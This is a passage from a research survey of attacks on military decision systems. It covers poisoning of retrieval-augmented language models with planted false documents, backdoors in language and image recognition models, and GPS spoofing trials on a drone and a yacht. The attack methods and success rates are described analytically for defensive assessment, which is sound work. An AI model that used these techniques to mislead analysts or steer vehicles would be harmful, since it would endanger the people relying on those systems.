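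The main experiment used 100 questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which draw on Wikipedia, and MS MARCO, which uses web pages. HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts. The collections held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts each, and the attacker planted five more for each question. The attacker could not read the collection or query the system. The attack's success rate ranged from 88 to 99 per cent across eight language models. Without an attack, the default model, Google's PaLM 2, answered 70 to 83 per cent of the questions correctly.

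These rates depend heavily on how many texts the search returned. It returned five, as many as the attacker had planted, so the model often received almost nothing but planted texts. When the researchers raised the number to 50, the success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41 per cent. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the search results contain more false texts than texts with the correct answer.

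### Attacks with one document

Two stronger attacks need only one planted document per question. In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the document in the style of the model's own step-by-step reasoning, so that the model is more likely to follow it to the false conclusion. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disguise the false answer as a correction by presenting the true answer as an earlier record that an authority has since revised. In one example, a television season had 23 episodes, but the model answered 24 after the planted document cited a production record with that number.

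The table gives success rates in per cent, each for 100 questions.

| Attack | Planted texts | Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, tested by Zou and colleagues | 5 | PaLM 2 | 97 | 99 | 91 |
| PoisonedRAG, tested by Zhao and colleagues | 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 33 | 14 |
| Imitated reasoning, Song and colleagues | 1 | Qwen3 | 74 | 80 | 71 |
| Imitated reasoning, Song and colleagues | 1 | GLM-4.5 | 52 | 71 | 59 |
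| False correction, Zhao and colleagues | 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 82 | 82 | 40 |

The groups used different models, search software and scoring, so the rows allow only a rough comparison. The comparison within a single study is more reliable. With the same model and one document, the false correction succeeded more than twice as often as PoisonedRAG. On MS MARCO, however, an older single-document method succeeded in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the false correction. Against three other models, the false correction succeeded in 24 to 81 per cent of cases.

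In Song and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 on MS MARCO, the search found the planted document for 91 per cent of the questions, and the model then gave the false answer in 78 per cent of those cases, for an overall success rate of 71 per cent. To reach that rate, the attacker had to question the system, see its reasoning and retrieved texts, and revise the document up to three times. The first drafts succeeded in only 40 per cent of cases. Documents tuned to one model usually worked less well on another.

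Some of these rates depend on what counts as success. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one PoisonedRAG text for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The false answer appeared in 60 replies, but a second language model judged that only 35 endorsed it. Their figures also imply that at least 13 replies contained the "false" answer without any planted text.

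The correction matters most when the model sees one false text among several genuine ones and discusses both kinds. Zou and colleagues had people check the replies to Natural Questions for the original attack with five texts, and the results were similar, at 98 per cent instead of 97 for PaLM 2 and 92 instead of 97 for GPT-4. Song and colleagues checked every outcome by hand. Zhao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a reply endorsed the false answer, and in a manual review of 150 of its judgements, 98 per cent were accurate.

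### Closed military collections

All these retrieval experiments used public text, and the researchers planted the documents themselves. That is a reasonable shortcut for public sources. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. An outsider has no such access to a classified database. Zou and colleagues name insiders as the route into private collections, and an army can vet its staff and log who adds what.

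A collection that outsiders cannot open may still contain a lot of text that outsiders wrote. Military intelligence files include intercepted messages, captured papers and social media posts, any of which the enemy may have written. An adversary who expects interception can write a message to be intercepted. Armies have long deceived one another this way, but the text can now be designed for the search software and the language model as well as for the analyst.

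Preventing outsiders from asking the system questions gives limited protection. It would rule out the repeated revisions that Song and colleagues relied on, but PoisonedRAG did not require access to the system. Zhao and colleagues tested their attack with and without letting the attacker ask six questions before writing the document. Without the questions, the success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent on Natural Questions and changed less on the other two datasets. None of the differences was statistically significant. The attacker's main obstacle is therefore getting the document into the collection.

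The attacker also has to guess what an analyst will ask. The exact wording matters little. When Zou and colleagues had a language model rephrase the questions, their attack still succeeded in 79 to 93 per cent of cases. The subject is harder to predict. All the experiments used questions that the attacker had picked in advance, mostly with short factual answers. An adversary could expect somebody to ask a question of that type, such as "Who controls the bridge?", but the published success rates provide little evidence about broader requests, such as one to assess everything known about a district.

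An intercepted message may also be translated or summarised before it reaches the collection, which could remove whatever made it effective. The closest evidence is a test in which software rewrote the retrieved passages before the model received them. The false-correction attack then succeeded in 63, 77 and 39 per cent of cases on the three question sets, compared with 82, 82 and 40 per cent without rewriting. A false correction can survive rewording because its effect depends on its content rather than its exact wording. It would also blend in with military reports, which contain many genuine corrections, such as notices that a unit has moved.

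A closed collection could be more vulnerable than the public ones in one respect. Language models have often learned the answers to Wikipedia questions in training, and the search usually finds genuine passages that support those answers. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that models tend to rely on such knowledge over a document that contradicts it. But no model has learned from the web who held a particular bridge this morning, and the collection may contain only one genuine report about it. With less to contradict it, a false report that got in could succeed more often than those in the experiments.

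Closing the collection does not protect the language model that searches it from poisoned training data. If the developer trained the model on web text, someone could have planted a backdoor years before an army bought the product. The attacker would still have to get the trigger into the analyst's files, perhaps in a message meant to be intercepted, and the backdoor would have to survive all later training.

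Regression models like those in the warfarin study can learn from an organisation's own records, so insiders may be able to poison them. An army that predicts fuel use or vehicle repairs from its units' reports may have only a few hundred examples for a rare type of vehicle. A few dozen false entries could then distort the forecast, and the people who file those reports are best placed to make them.

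## Training experiments with military target recognition

Pictures of military vehicles are scarce, at least outside classified archives. Developers of target recognition software therefore often start from public image collections and models that others have trained on them. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested the effect of tampering with such images. In their experiments, poisoning worked much less well than it did on language models.

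### A patch that turns tanks into trucks

For *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,456 images from public sources, showing 2,438 vehicles in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks. They used the images to train two object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, both already trained on ordinary pictures. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and classifies it.

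The attack was a modified version of BadDet, a method from 2022. The researchers blended a small colourful square patch into the top-left corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". If the backdoor works, the patch makes the detector classify every vehicle in the image as a military truck. An enemy might attach a printed patch to a tank or a building that the other side is likely to photograph. The same backdoor would make the detector identify a civilian car as a military target.

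The researchers poisoned 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training images and tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across. They measured performance on clean images with the F1 score, which combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of objects it finds. The table gives the range across the nine patch sizes, in per cent.

| Detector | Images poisoned | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
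|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0 | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 17.3–28.9 | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40 | 35.0–52.2 | 62.0–75.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 0 | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20 | 5.2–10.0 | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30 | 17.3–39.4 | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40 | 37.1–49.5 | 64.6–76.7 |

With 20 per cent of the images poisoned, the attack succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. The highest success rate, 52.2 per cent, required poisoning 40 per cent of the images and using the largest patch. That detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5, a drop that any developer with a correctly labelled test set would notice.

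### How much the patch contributed

Even these success rates probably overstate the effect of the patch, because they also count any errors the patch didn't cause. Every poisoned image has wrong labels as well as a patch, so at 40 per cent poisoning, roughly two in five tanks in the training set are labelled "military truck". The detector can learn the backdoor, which is that the patch means "truck", but it can also learn that things that look like tanks are often trucks, and then it will mislabel tanks with or without a patch.

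Liezenga and colleagues found that, in many cases, their poisoned detectors put clean images in the truck class about as often as patched ones, or more often. If a detector calls 45 of 100 tanks trucks when the patch is in the picture, and 45 of 100 when it isn't, the attack success rate is 45 per cent even though the patch had no effect. They leave open how much of the measured success came from the patch.

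Two patterns in the results also suggest that the labels, more than the patch, explain the attack success rates. A 50-pixel patch has 25 times the area of a 10-pixel one and should be easier to learn, yet success did not rise consistently with size. At 40 per cent poisoning, the version of each detector that scored best on clean images had the lowest attack success rate, as one would expect if both numbers mostly reflected general confusion. The 52.2 per cent result fits this explanation less well because that detector had the second-best clean score in its group, so the large patch may have had some effect there.

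One better control is to measure how often a wrong trigger produces the attacker's chosen answer. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), an early paper on the subject, did this and held that the rate should be 0 per cent for an effective attack. Another would be to train a detector on the same wrong labels without any patch.

A detector that mistakes civilian cars for military trucks endangers the people in those cars, with or without a patch. A working backdoor would also let the attacker choose when the mistake happens, which the TNO attack did not reliably do.

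### Finding the patch

The same study presents a method, also called AutoDetect, for finding patched images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The researchers trained theirs on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. It rebuilds ordinary scenery fairly well but makes larger errors on a patch, which looks unlike anything in normal photographs.

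AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error at every pixel, slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the picture, and averages the error inside the window at each position. The highest average is the picture's score. The software flags the picture if this score is unusually high compared with the window averages from a set of images known to be clean, for example above 95 per cent of them. For the military images, 99 clean pictures were enough to set this threshold, and a person could check that many by hand.

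The researchers tested AutoDetect on each test image twice, once clean and once with a 25-pixel patch at a random place. It had an AUROC of 0.941 on the military images and 0.965 on COCO. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. PAD, an earlier patch finder, scored 0.902 on the military images but only 0.633 on COCO, where the scenes vary more.

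AUROC does not depend on how common poisoned images are, but the amount of human checking does. If 50 of 10,000 training images are poisoned, a threshold that catches 90 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the clean ones would flag 45 poisoned images and 995 clean ones. Someone would then have to check about a thousand images instead of all ten thousand.

AutoDetect failed to detect small patches on COCO. It scored 0.503 for a 10-pixel patch, no better than guessing, because the patch fills only 16 per cent of the window and averaging hides it. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a detector, but in their attack the 10-pixel patch produced the highest success rate at 30 per cent poisoning, although wrong labels may also explain that result. AutoDetect does not use the labels, so it would miss an attack that changed only those. The researchers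 also did not test whether removing the flagged images and retraining repairs the detector.

### Backdoors in radar images

An attacker can make small changes to a radar image that pass for speckle, the grain that appears because echoes from neighbouring points interfere with one another. Speckle is stronger where the image is brighter.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, tested backdoors on two public sets of synthetic aperture radar images. MSTAR, which dates from the 1990s, supplied 2,814 training images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank. OpenSARShip supplied 1,200 training images of six kinds of ship. The task was simpler than TNO's because the software only had to classify each image, not find the object first.

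The experiment used federated learning, in which several sites train models on their own images and a server combines the models, so no site has to share its images. Allied armies might find that attractive. Some of the ten sites in the experiment were malicious. They added a bright three-by-three-pixel spot to some of their images and gave those images a label the attacker chose. They hid the spot in the image's low frequencies, the broad variations in brightness that hold most of a radar image's energy.

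When the malicious sites poisoned 10 per cent of their MSTAR images, the attack on the undefended system succeeded 88.5 per cent of the time. The success rate rose to 95.7 per cent with 20 per cent of the images poisoned and 97.3 per cent with 30 per cent. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 95 per cent without an attack to 91.2, 88.7 and 85.3 per cent at the three poisoning levels. Poisoning in a single round of training succeeded 92 per cent of the time on the vehicles and 94 per cent on the ships when the sites held similar mixes of images.

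The classifier got about 9 per cent of clean images wrong but 88.5 per cent of images with the trigger, so its ordinary error rate can't explain these results. The poisoning rates apply only to the malicious sites, so the poisoned share of all training images is smaller. If two of ten equally large sites were malicious, 10 per cent of their images would be 2 per cent of the total, or about 56 images. That share is only roughly comparable to a poisoning rate in ordinary training, since a malicious site in federated learning controls the whole model update it sends to the server, not just its images.

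Hou and colleagues ran the attack to test a defence that checks the sites' updates for unusual patterns and gives suspicious sites less weight. The defence cut the three success rates to between 3 and 9 per cent.

They designed the trigger to be imperceptible but did not measure how visible it was. In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) used software that starts from random pixels with random noise and searches for triggers that succeed often while changing the image as little as possible. It measures the change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In tests on MSTAR and a set of ship images called FUSAR-Ship, with six types of neural network, their triggers succeeded more often and changed the images less than five earlier attacks. A small numerical change is usually hard to see, but nobody asked radar analysts to look for it.

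An attacker needs access to the file to hide a trigger in a finished radar image. That is plausible for training data but much less so for an image that a satellite has just taken of the battlefield, where the attacker would instead need a physical object that reflects radar in the right way. Hou and colleagues based their bright spot on earlier work on triggers that could be built, but they added it with software. Attacks on already trained radar classifiers face the same difficulty, so *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) allows the attacker only to place reflecting points on the target. The TNO patches were also digital, and a printed patch on a tank might cover only a few pixels in an image taken from a drone.

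### Whether images need more poison than text

Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of their largest model's training text, while the TNO attack had to poison 40 per cent of the images to succeed half the time. Much of that gap arises because the TNO collection is far smaller. Twenty per cent of it is at most 291 images, about as many as the documents that reliably planted a backdoor in a language model. But poisoning that share of the images gave a success rate of no more than 10 per cent, so the difference in size does not explain the whole gap.

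The reason does not seem to be that the data are pictures. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training pictures of animals and vehicles. With 100 of them (0.2 per cent) poisoned, the attack succeeded 66 to 97 per cent of the time on five of six networks, and accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. On the sixth network, the attack almost always failed with 0.4 per cent of the pictures poisoned but succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 1 per cent poisoned.

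The small size of the military collection is not a good explanation either. In *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023), an attack with only 30 poisoned pictures in a set of 4,921 portraits succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time. The original BadDet attack succeeded only 48.5 per cent of the time on COCO, even with 30 per cent of the pictures poisoned, which amounts to tens of thousands. Liezenga and colleagues quote that figure for YOLOv3, one of the detectors they also used. A larger military collection might therefore not have made the attack reliable either.

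The same attack can have a higher poisoning rate in a dataset with fewer classes. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023), the attacker altered 60 per cent of the pictures in the target class and left the labels correct. That was 3 per cent of one dataset and 0.6 per cent of another, because each had many classes. In a dataset with three classes of equal size, it would be 20 per cent.

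The task probably matters more. BadDet's patch sits in a corner of the picture and has to change the label of every vehicle. A classifier gives the whole picture a single label, so the trigger has only that label to change. *BadDet+* (2026) examined a variant in which the trigger affects only the object it is attached to. With the original BadDet method, three detectors trained on COCO gave that object the false class more than 99 per cent of the time.

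That last figure also depends on whether an attack counts as successful when the detector still reports the true class. This happened in 45 to 76 per cent of cases, presumably in a second box, so an operator might have seen the same vehicle marked as both a tank and a truck. The improved attack in *BadDet+* reduced this to about 2 to 3 per cent, but the two attacks appear equally effective if success is measured only by the false label.

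Attacks on the same task can differ severalfold in how much poisoned training data they need. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes an attack on software that recognises how a radio signal encodes information. The attack succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, while two earlier attacks needed 12 and 15 per cent. Attacks also become harder when the attacker wants to be able to choose any class at the moment of the attack. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) reports that simple patch triggers then stayed below 50 per cent success at 10 per cent poisoning, although its new method reached 100 per cent on almost all the datasets.

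The behaviour in the language experiments was also easier to plant. Only the trigger predicts gibberish, whereas a detector trained on a tank labelled "truck" can link the label to either the patch or the vehicle's shape. Souly and colleagues also compared passages with and without the trigger, which removed the kind of baseline error that makes the TNO figures harder to interpret.

The weak TNO result therefore has more to do with this version of BadDet than with military images. Liezenga and colleagues call poisoning attacks on object detectors underdeveloped, and expect much greater risks if someone adapts the stealthier attacks on classifiers to detectors. It remains unclear whether a fixed number of poisoned pictures is enough regardless of the collection's size, because the experiments on CIFAR-10 and the portraits varied the amount of poison within a collection of fixed size. A test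 would need to keep the number of poisoned pictures constant while adding clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did with text.

### From public pictures to classified systems

No public experiment has poisoned a targeting system that an army uses. Researchers use substitutes, which differ from real systems in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. The TNO collection contains mostly photographs taken from the ground, with large vehicles, while much military imagery comes from the air. In *NUDT4MSTAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the widely used MSTAR radar collection as outdated and introduce a replacement with 40 types of target.

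Public radar sets can also make a classifier look better than it is. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) describes classifiers that rely more on the ground around a vehicle than on the vehicle, because the backgrounds in the data are so uniform. High accuracy on such a set may not carry over to a new place. A classifier that depends on accidental features might learn a trigger more easily than one trained on varied scenes, though nobody seems to have tested this guess.

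Small test sets make results unreliable. *基于动量迭代快速梯度符号的SAR-ATR深度神经网络黑盒攻击算法*, a Chinese study of attacks on radar classifiers, used only 334 training images and 86 test images from the FUSAR-Ship dataset. Before any attack, the classifiers correctly identified 68 to 73 per cent of the ships, compared with 95 to nearly 100 per cent of the MSTAR vehicles. With so many existing errors, a backdoor's success rate on the ship data would be hard to interpret.

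The experiments show that ordinary recognition networks, of the kinds military developers can download, will learn a backdoor from radar images if an attacker controls enough of the training data. They can't show how much of a classified collection an enemy controls. An insider who could relabel 40 per cent of it would have simpler ways to do damage, but a few dozen altered images from one contractor or ally are easier to imagine. An attacker could also poison the public images used to train the starting model. The TNO team poisoned only the military images used in later training, so its results do not show whether a backdoor planted earlier would survive that training.

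The experiments also don't test whether a human analyst would catch the software's errors. An analyst looking at a photograph can see that a vehicle labeled "truck" has a gun turret. Speckled radar images are much harder to check by eye, so analysts would probably miss more of the false labels on them.

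## Field trials of false satellite navigation signals

False signals that agree with one another can pass a residual check, but only once a receiver has accepted them. Few trials test whether an attacker can make a receiver accept them, because most countries forbid nearly all ground broadcasts on satellite navigation frequencies. *Jammertest* (2026), by the organisers of a yearly Norwegian test week of the same name, says the exceptions are mainly for military exercises.

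### How a receiver computes its position

Each navigation satellite transmits a repeating code, along with data about its orbit and the time. The receiver generates the same code and shifts its copy until the two line up. It uses the shift to work out when the signal arrived, then multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. The satellites orbit at about 20,000 kilometres, so a signal from directly overhead takes roughly 0.07 seconds to arrive.

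With a perfect clock, a receiver would need only three distances. The first puts it somewhere on a sphere around one satellite, the second narrows that to a circle, and the third leaves two points, one of them usually far from the Earth's surface. But receivers have cheap clocks, and an error of a millionth of a second changes every distance by 300 metres. Leaving out small errors such as delays in the atmosphere, the measured distance to satellite i is

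ρᵢ = √((x − Xᵢ)² + (y − Yᵢ)² + (z − Zᵢ)²) + c·b.

The square root is the true distance between the receiver at (x, y, z) and the satellite at (Xᵢ, Yᵢ, Zᵢ), c is the speed of light, and b is how far ahead the receiver's clock is. Each satellite broadcasts its position, so the receiver needs four satellites to solve for the four unknowns x, y, z and b.

If an attacker delays all the signals equally, only b changes, and the receiver reports the right place but the wrong time. To change the reported position, the attacker has to shift the signals by different amounts. For example, to make a receiver appear 30 metres higher, the attacker must make the signal from a satellite directly overhead arrive a ten-millionth of a second earlier, while hardly changing the signal from a satellite near the horizon.

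According to Bhatti and Humphreys in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, civil signals are easy to imitate because they are unencrypted, carry no proof of origin, follow a public specification and contain highly predictable data. This lets any manufacturer build a receiver, but it also lets anyone with the right skills generate the signals. Military signals use codes that outsiders cannot predict. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) notes that satellite signals are also weak by the time they reach the ground. Even a small transmitter nearby can produce a stronger signal.

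### Gradual and crude takeovers

A research group at the University of Texas at Austin, led by the engineer Todd Humphreys, built a device that takes over a receiver without visibly interrupting its operation. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes how it works. The device receives the real signals and produces copies that match them to within a few metres at the victim's antenna. At first the copies are too weak to have any effect. The attacker then makes them slightly stronger than the real signals, and the receiver starts to follow them. The computed position does not change yet, because the real and false signals still match. The attacker then gradually shifts the timing of the copies, which moves the computed position.

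In a crude takeover, the false signals are not aligned with the real ones. A receiver that is following the real signals may ignore the false ones until the attacker jams or overpowers it. It then searches again and finds the stronger false signals. *Jammertest* calls the result a "new sky", with different satellites from a moment before, which makes the attack easier to detect. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that at the 2024 event, a receiver's time and position both jumped once the false signals were strong enough.

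The Texas group reported that its gradual method worked on every civil receiver it tried. However, *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* (2025), which combined measurements made on foot with laboratory simulation, found that smartphones readily accepted false signals after jamming but were difficult to take over smoothly without jamming them first.

Humphreys told PBS NewsHour that about four doctoral students took several years to develop the Texas device, but that someone without their training could operate a copy. Shepard and colleagues estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build one from scratch with a year's work. The equipment has since become easier to obtain. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) cites a security catalogue that rates gradual takeovers as highly unlikely because of the knowledge and materials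 they require. However, the paper's own setup for testing such an attack on a commercial vehicle unit uses public software and an off-the-shelf radio.

### The drone trials of 2012

In December 2011 Iran captured a CIA surveillance drone, and an Iranian engineer said Iran had spoofed its GPS. Shepard and colleagues called the claim highly questionable because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. But Congress was about to open US airspace to civil drones, which would rely on unencrypted signals. The Department of Homeland Security invited the Texas group to test a civil drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico.

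The department required the researchers to bring their own target, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account from WNCG, the university's wireless research centre. They chose the Hornet Mini, an $80,000 unmanned helicopter about one and a half metres long, of a type police forces use. On 19 June 2012 it hovered about 18 metres above a sandy basin while the spoofing device transmitted from a hilltop some 620 metres away.

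The false signals captured the drone's receiver at once. The researchers then made the receiver report a false velocity, so that the drone appeared to be leaving its assigned spot, and the autopilot compensated by flying the opposite way. When the false signals indicated a climb, the drone descended. A safety pilot took manual control just before it would have hit the ground.

The Hornet Mini also had an altimeter, which should limit a spoofer's influence because it measures height independently of GPS. The drone's software took height readings from the altimeter rather than GPS, but it used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the drone's next height before correcting the prediction with the altimeter. The false speed distorted the height estimate enough to bring the drone down. An extra sensor therefore gives little protection if a spoofer can still distort the estimate through another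 measurement.

In the tests at White Sands and on the university campus, the researchers controlled the drone in all three dimensions, but only for short periods. To steer a captured drone, the attacker has to know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues concluded that crashing a drone with false signals is not difficult, but controlling it precisely is difficult.

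The accounts differ on how the drone was configured. The researchers describe it as unaltered, as the manufacturer sells it. Rees (2012), in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, reports that the manufacturer equips all its drones with a mode for flying without GPS, and that this mode was off because the test required a drone that relied on GPS. The trial is therefore good evidence about drones without such a mode, but it did not test whether the mode would have detected the attack.

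### The yacht trial of 2013

The drone's autopilot acted on the false position without human approval. A ship's electronic chart is a simple decision-support system because it shows the position to a person, who decides how to steer. In June 2013 the Texas group tested one on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht travelling from Monaco to Rhodes.

The researchers had been invited aboard the yacht and had the owner's permission, according to MarineLink's *GPS Spoofing and the Potential Perils to Ships at Sea*. The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reports that the captain, Andrew Schofield, and the crew knew about the trial in advance. It took place in international waters about 30 miles off Italy. From the upper deck, the researchers sent false signals towards the yacht's GPS antennas above the bridge. They got the yacht's true position from a separate antenna, placed where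 the false signals hardly reached it.

The captain's task was to keep the yacht within 200 metres of a planned line. Let e be the yacht's true distance to the right of that line and m the false offset that the attacker introduces. The chart then shows the yacht at

e − m.

Whoever steers tries to bring this number back to zero, at which point e equals m. Suppose the yacht is exactly on the line but the chart shows it 50 metres to the left. The captain steers right until the chart shows the yacht on the line, when it is actually 50 metres to the right. By increasing m slowly, the attacker can make the captain's corrections take the yacht off course.

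An autopilot following a planned track would make the same mistake as the captain, and Bhatti and Humphreys use the same equations for both. PBS NewsHour reported that the autopilot moved the yacht, but the technical paper says the captain made the corrections.

The researchers first introduced a false sideways drift of half a metre per second. Once the yacht was 200 metres off its line, they raised the drift to two metres per second. They stopped increasing the offset at 700 metres, which left the yacht on a course parallel to the planned one. The first 200 metres would take about seven minutes at these rates, and the next 500 metres a little over four. The yacht was moving at about 15 knots, so the captain would have had to turn less than 4 degrees to cancel the slower drift and about 15 degrees to cancel the faster one.

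UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* reports that the chart on the bridge showed the yacht moving in a straight line while its wake visibly curved. Humphreys said that everyone aboard could feel the turn, but The Maritime Executive describes the course changes as too subtle for the crew to detect. Both could be right if they refer to different stages. The crew expected the attack and had agreed to steer by the chart, so the trial cannot show how long an unsuspecting crew would have trusted the chart.

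### Why no alarm sounded on the yacht

Ships carry a second GPS receiver in case the first one fails. That does not help against spoofing, because the false signals reach both antennas. The equipment can also warn the crew when it loses the satellite signal, but the yacht's receivers never lost it.

The crew could still compare GPS with dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed through the water. The two normally differ a little because wind and currents push the ship sideways. The crew had no direct measurement of either and worked out the sideways push from this difference, so a false drift of half a metre per second, or about one knot, looked like an ordinary current. The yacht's speed log was also out of order, so the researchers had to assume a constant speed, on the basis that the engines stayed at full ahead.

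After the trial, Bhatti and Humphreys ran the recorded data through a detector they had designed for this kind of attack. It compares GPS with dead reckoning at fixed intervals, in this case every 250 seconds. If the interval is too short, the false drift between two checks is too small to stand out, and if it is too long, the ship may reach danger before the next check. They set the alarm threshold to allow about one false alarm a month. They calculated that even with the best interval, the hardest attacks to detect would have about a 90 per cent chance of pushing a ship 200 metres off course before the alarm went off.

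In the recorded data, the detector missed the slow drift. In four out of five runs, it caught the faster one before the yacht was 700 metres off course. The five runs used the same recording with the checks timed differently, so they provide little evidence of how often the detector would work at sea.

The danger depends on how much room a ship has. When the limit was 7 kilometres instead of 200 metres, the calculated risk of an undetected attack was close to zero. The researchers chose the narrow corridor to imitate the approach to a harbour, but the yacht was in open water, too far out for its radar to pick up the coast. A crew approaching a real harbour could also check its position against landmarks, buoys and the depth of the water. Bhatti and Humphreys accept that radar would help considerably if crews made full use of it, but they say many crews don't rely on comparing radar images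 with charts because the two often line up badly even without an attack. They also point out that radar does not show underwater rocks.

### Trials on current receivers

Much of the recent evidence comes from Jammertest. Norwegian authorities have held the full test week every year since 2022 around Bleik, a village on the Arctic island of Andøya, where mountains shield the mainland from the transmissions. The false signals can be closely aligned with the real ones or not.

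At the September 2026 event, 13 years after the yacht trial, false signals still constantly fooled simple receivers, according to the European Space Agency's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026). Phones showed their users in the middle of a lake or out at sea, and the time on smart watches jumped. Receivers also computed a position from a new encrypted signal that Europe's Galileo satellites transmitted for two hours, a step towards signals whose origin can be verified. The agency does not say how many receivers failed or how subtle the attacks were.

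TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying into the sea* (2026) describes a demonstration at the 2024 event in which engineers raised the strength of a false signal over about 40 minutes, until a map placed the test site, not the helicopter as the headline says, in the Norwegian Sea. The tracking screens also showed false routes for a rescue helicopter, with tight, overlapping turns.

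In ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*, a Norwegian air ambulance pilot says spoofing is worse than jamming because the crew cannot tell whether the helicopter or the signal has moved.

The effects at the 2024 event went beyond the receivers. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* reports failures in the timing of mobile phone masts and in crowd-sourced location databases. These databases locate masts and Wi-Fi transmitters using the positions that phones report, so a likely cause of the database failures is that phones reported false positions. Such errors could mislead people who were never within range of the false signals and could remain after the transmitter is off.

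Jammertest cannot provide a failure rate for the receivers on the market, because the organisers don't collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on participants to publish their findings. A company whose product failed has little reason to publish. Results may also depend on the site. Heublein, Cortés Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Characterizing Multi-Source Interference Effects at Jammertest Norway 2025*, trained software to recognise types of interference, using recordings from two test areas. The software was nearly 99 per cent accurate when it was trained and tested on recordings from the same area, but its accuracy dropped substantially when it was tested on recordings from the other.

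### Distance, encryption and other sensors

Both Texas trials took place at short range. The drone was 620 metres from the transmitter, and the yacht had the transmitter aboard. In Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, Humphreys said that the transmitter was aboard for convenience and that the attack would have worked from miles away, limited only by the curvature of the Earth. For two antennas 20 metres above the sea, that limit is roughly 35 kilometres. Transmitter power is probably not an obstacle, because the real satellite signals are so weak.

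Locating the target could be harder. In the yacht trial, the transmitter was on board and the researchers could read the ship's true position from their own antenna. An attacker at a distance would have to track the target continuously. Humphreys thought ordinary radar was adequate for tracking a ship but not a small drone, and said that at White Sands it had been difficult to keep the drone in the transmitter's line of sight once it dropped. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) announced plans for a test on a moving drone from 10 kilometres away, but the trial the group carried out the next year was the one on the yacht.

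Both trials used civil signals, so their results do not apply to receivers that accept only encrypted military signals, which an attacker cannot generate without the key. An attacker might still get around encryption, for example by rebroadcasting recorded signals. After the loss of the CIA drone, some experts suggested that an attacker could jam the military signals and spoof the civil ones if the drone's software was set to fall back on civil GPS. The Texas trials tested neither method.

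Other sensors can make an attack harder, depending on what they measure. Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) fed a simulated drone patterns of false positions like those now seen around the world. Some patterns made it crash, and a heading source that did not depend on satellites helped prevent this. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* examined how far false signals alone can control commercial drones from DJI and Autel, which also carry other navigation aids. Those tests took place in a closed chamber, so the researchers did not have to follow a drone across open country.

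The Texas trials tested the effects of a false position only on an autopilot and a ship's chart. They provide no evidence on whether targeting software would detect a 700-metre error in a reconnaissance drone's position, for example by matching the drone's photographs to a map.

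## Trials of false radar returns and false position broadcasts

Unlike a satellite navigation receiver, a radar transmits a signal and waits for the echo. To deceive it, an attacker has to answer that signal with something that passes for an echo. The position broadcasts of ships and aircraft are easier to fake because their receivers transmit nothing and take in whatever arrives.

### How radar measures distance and speed

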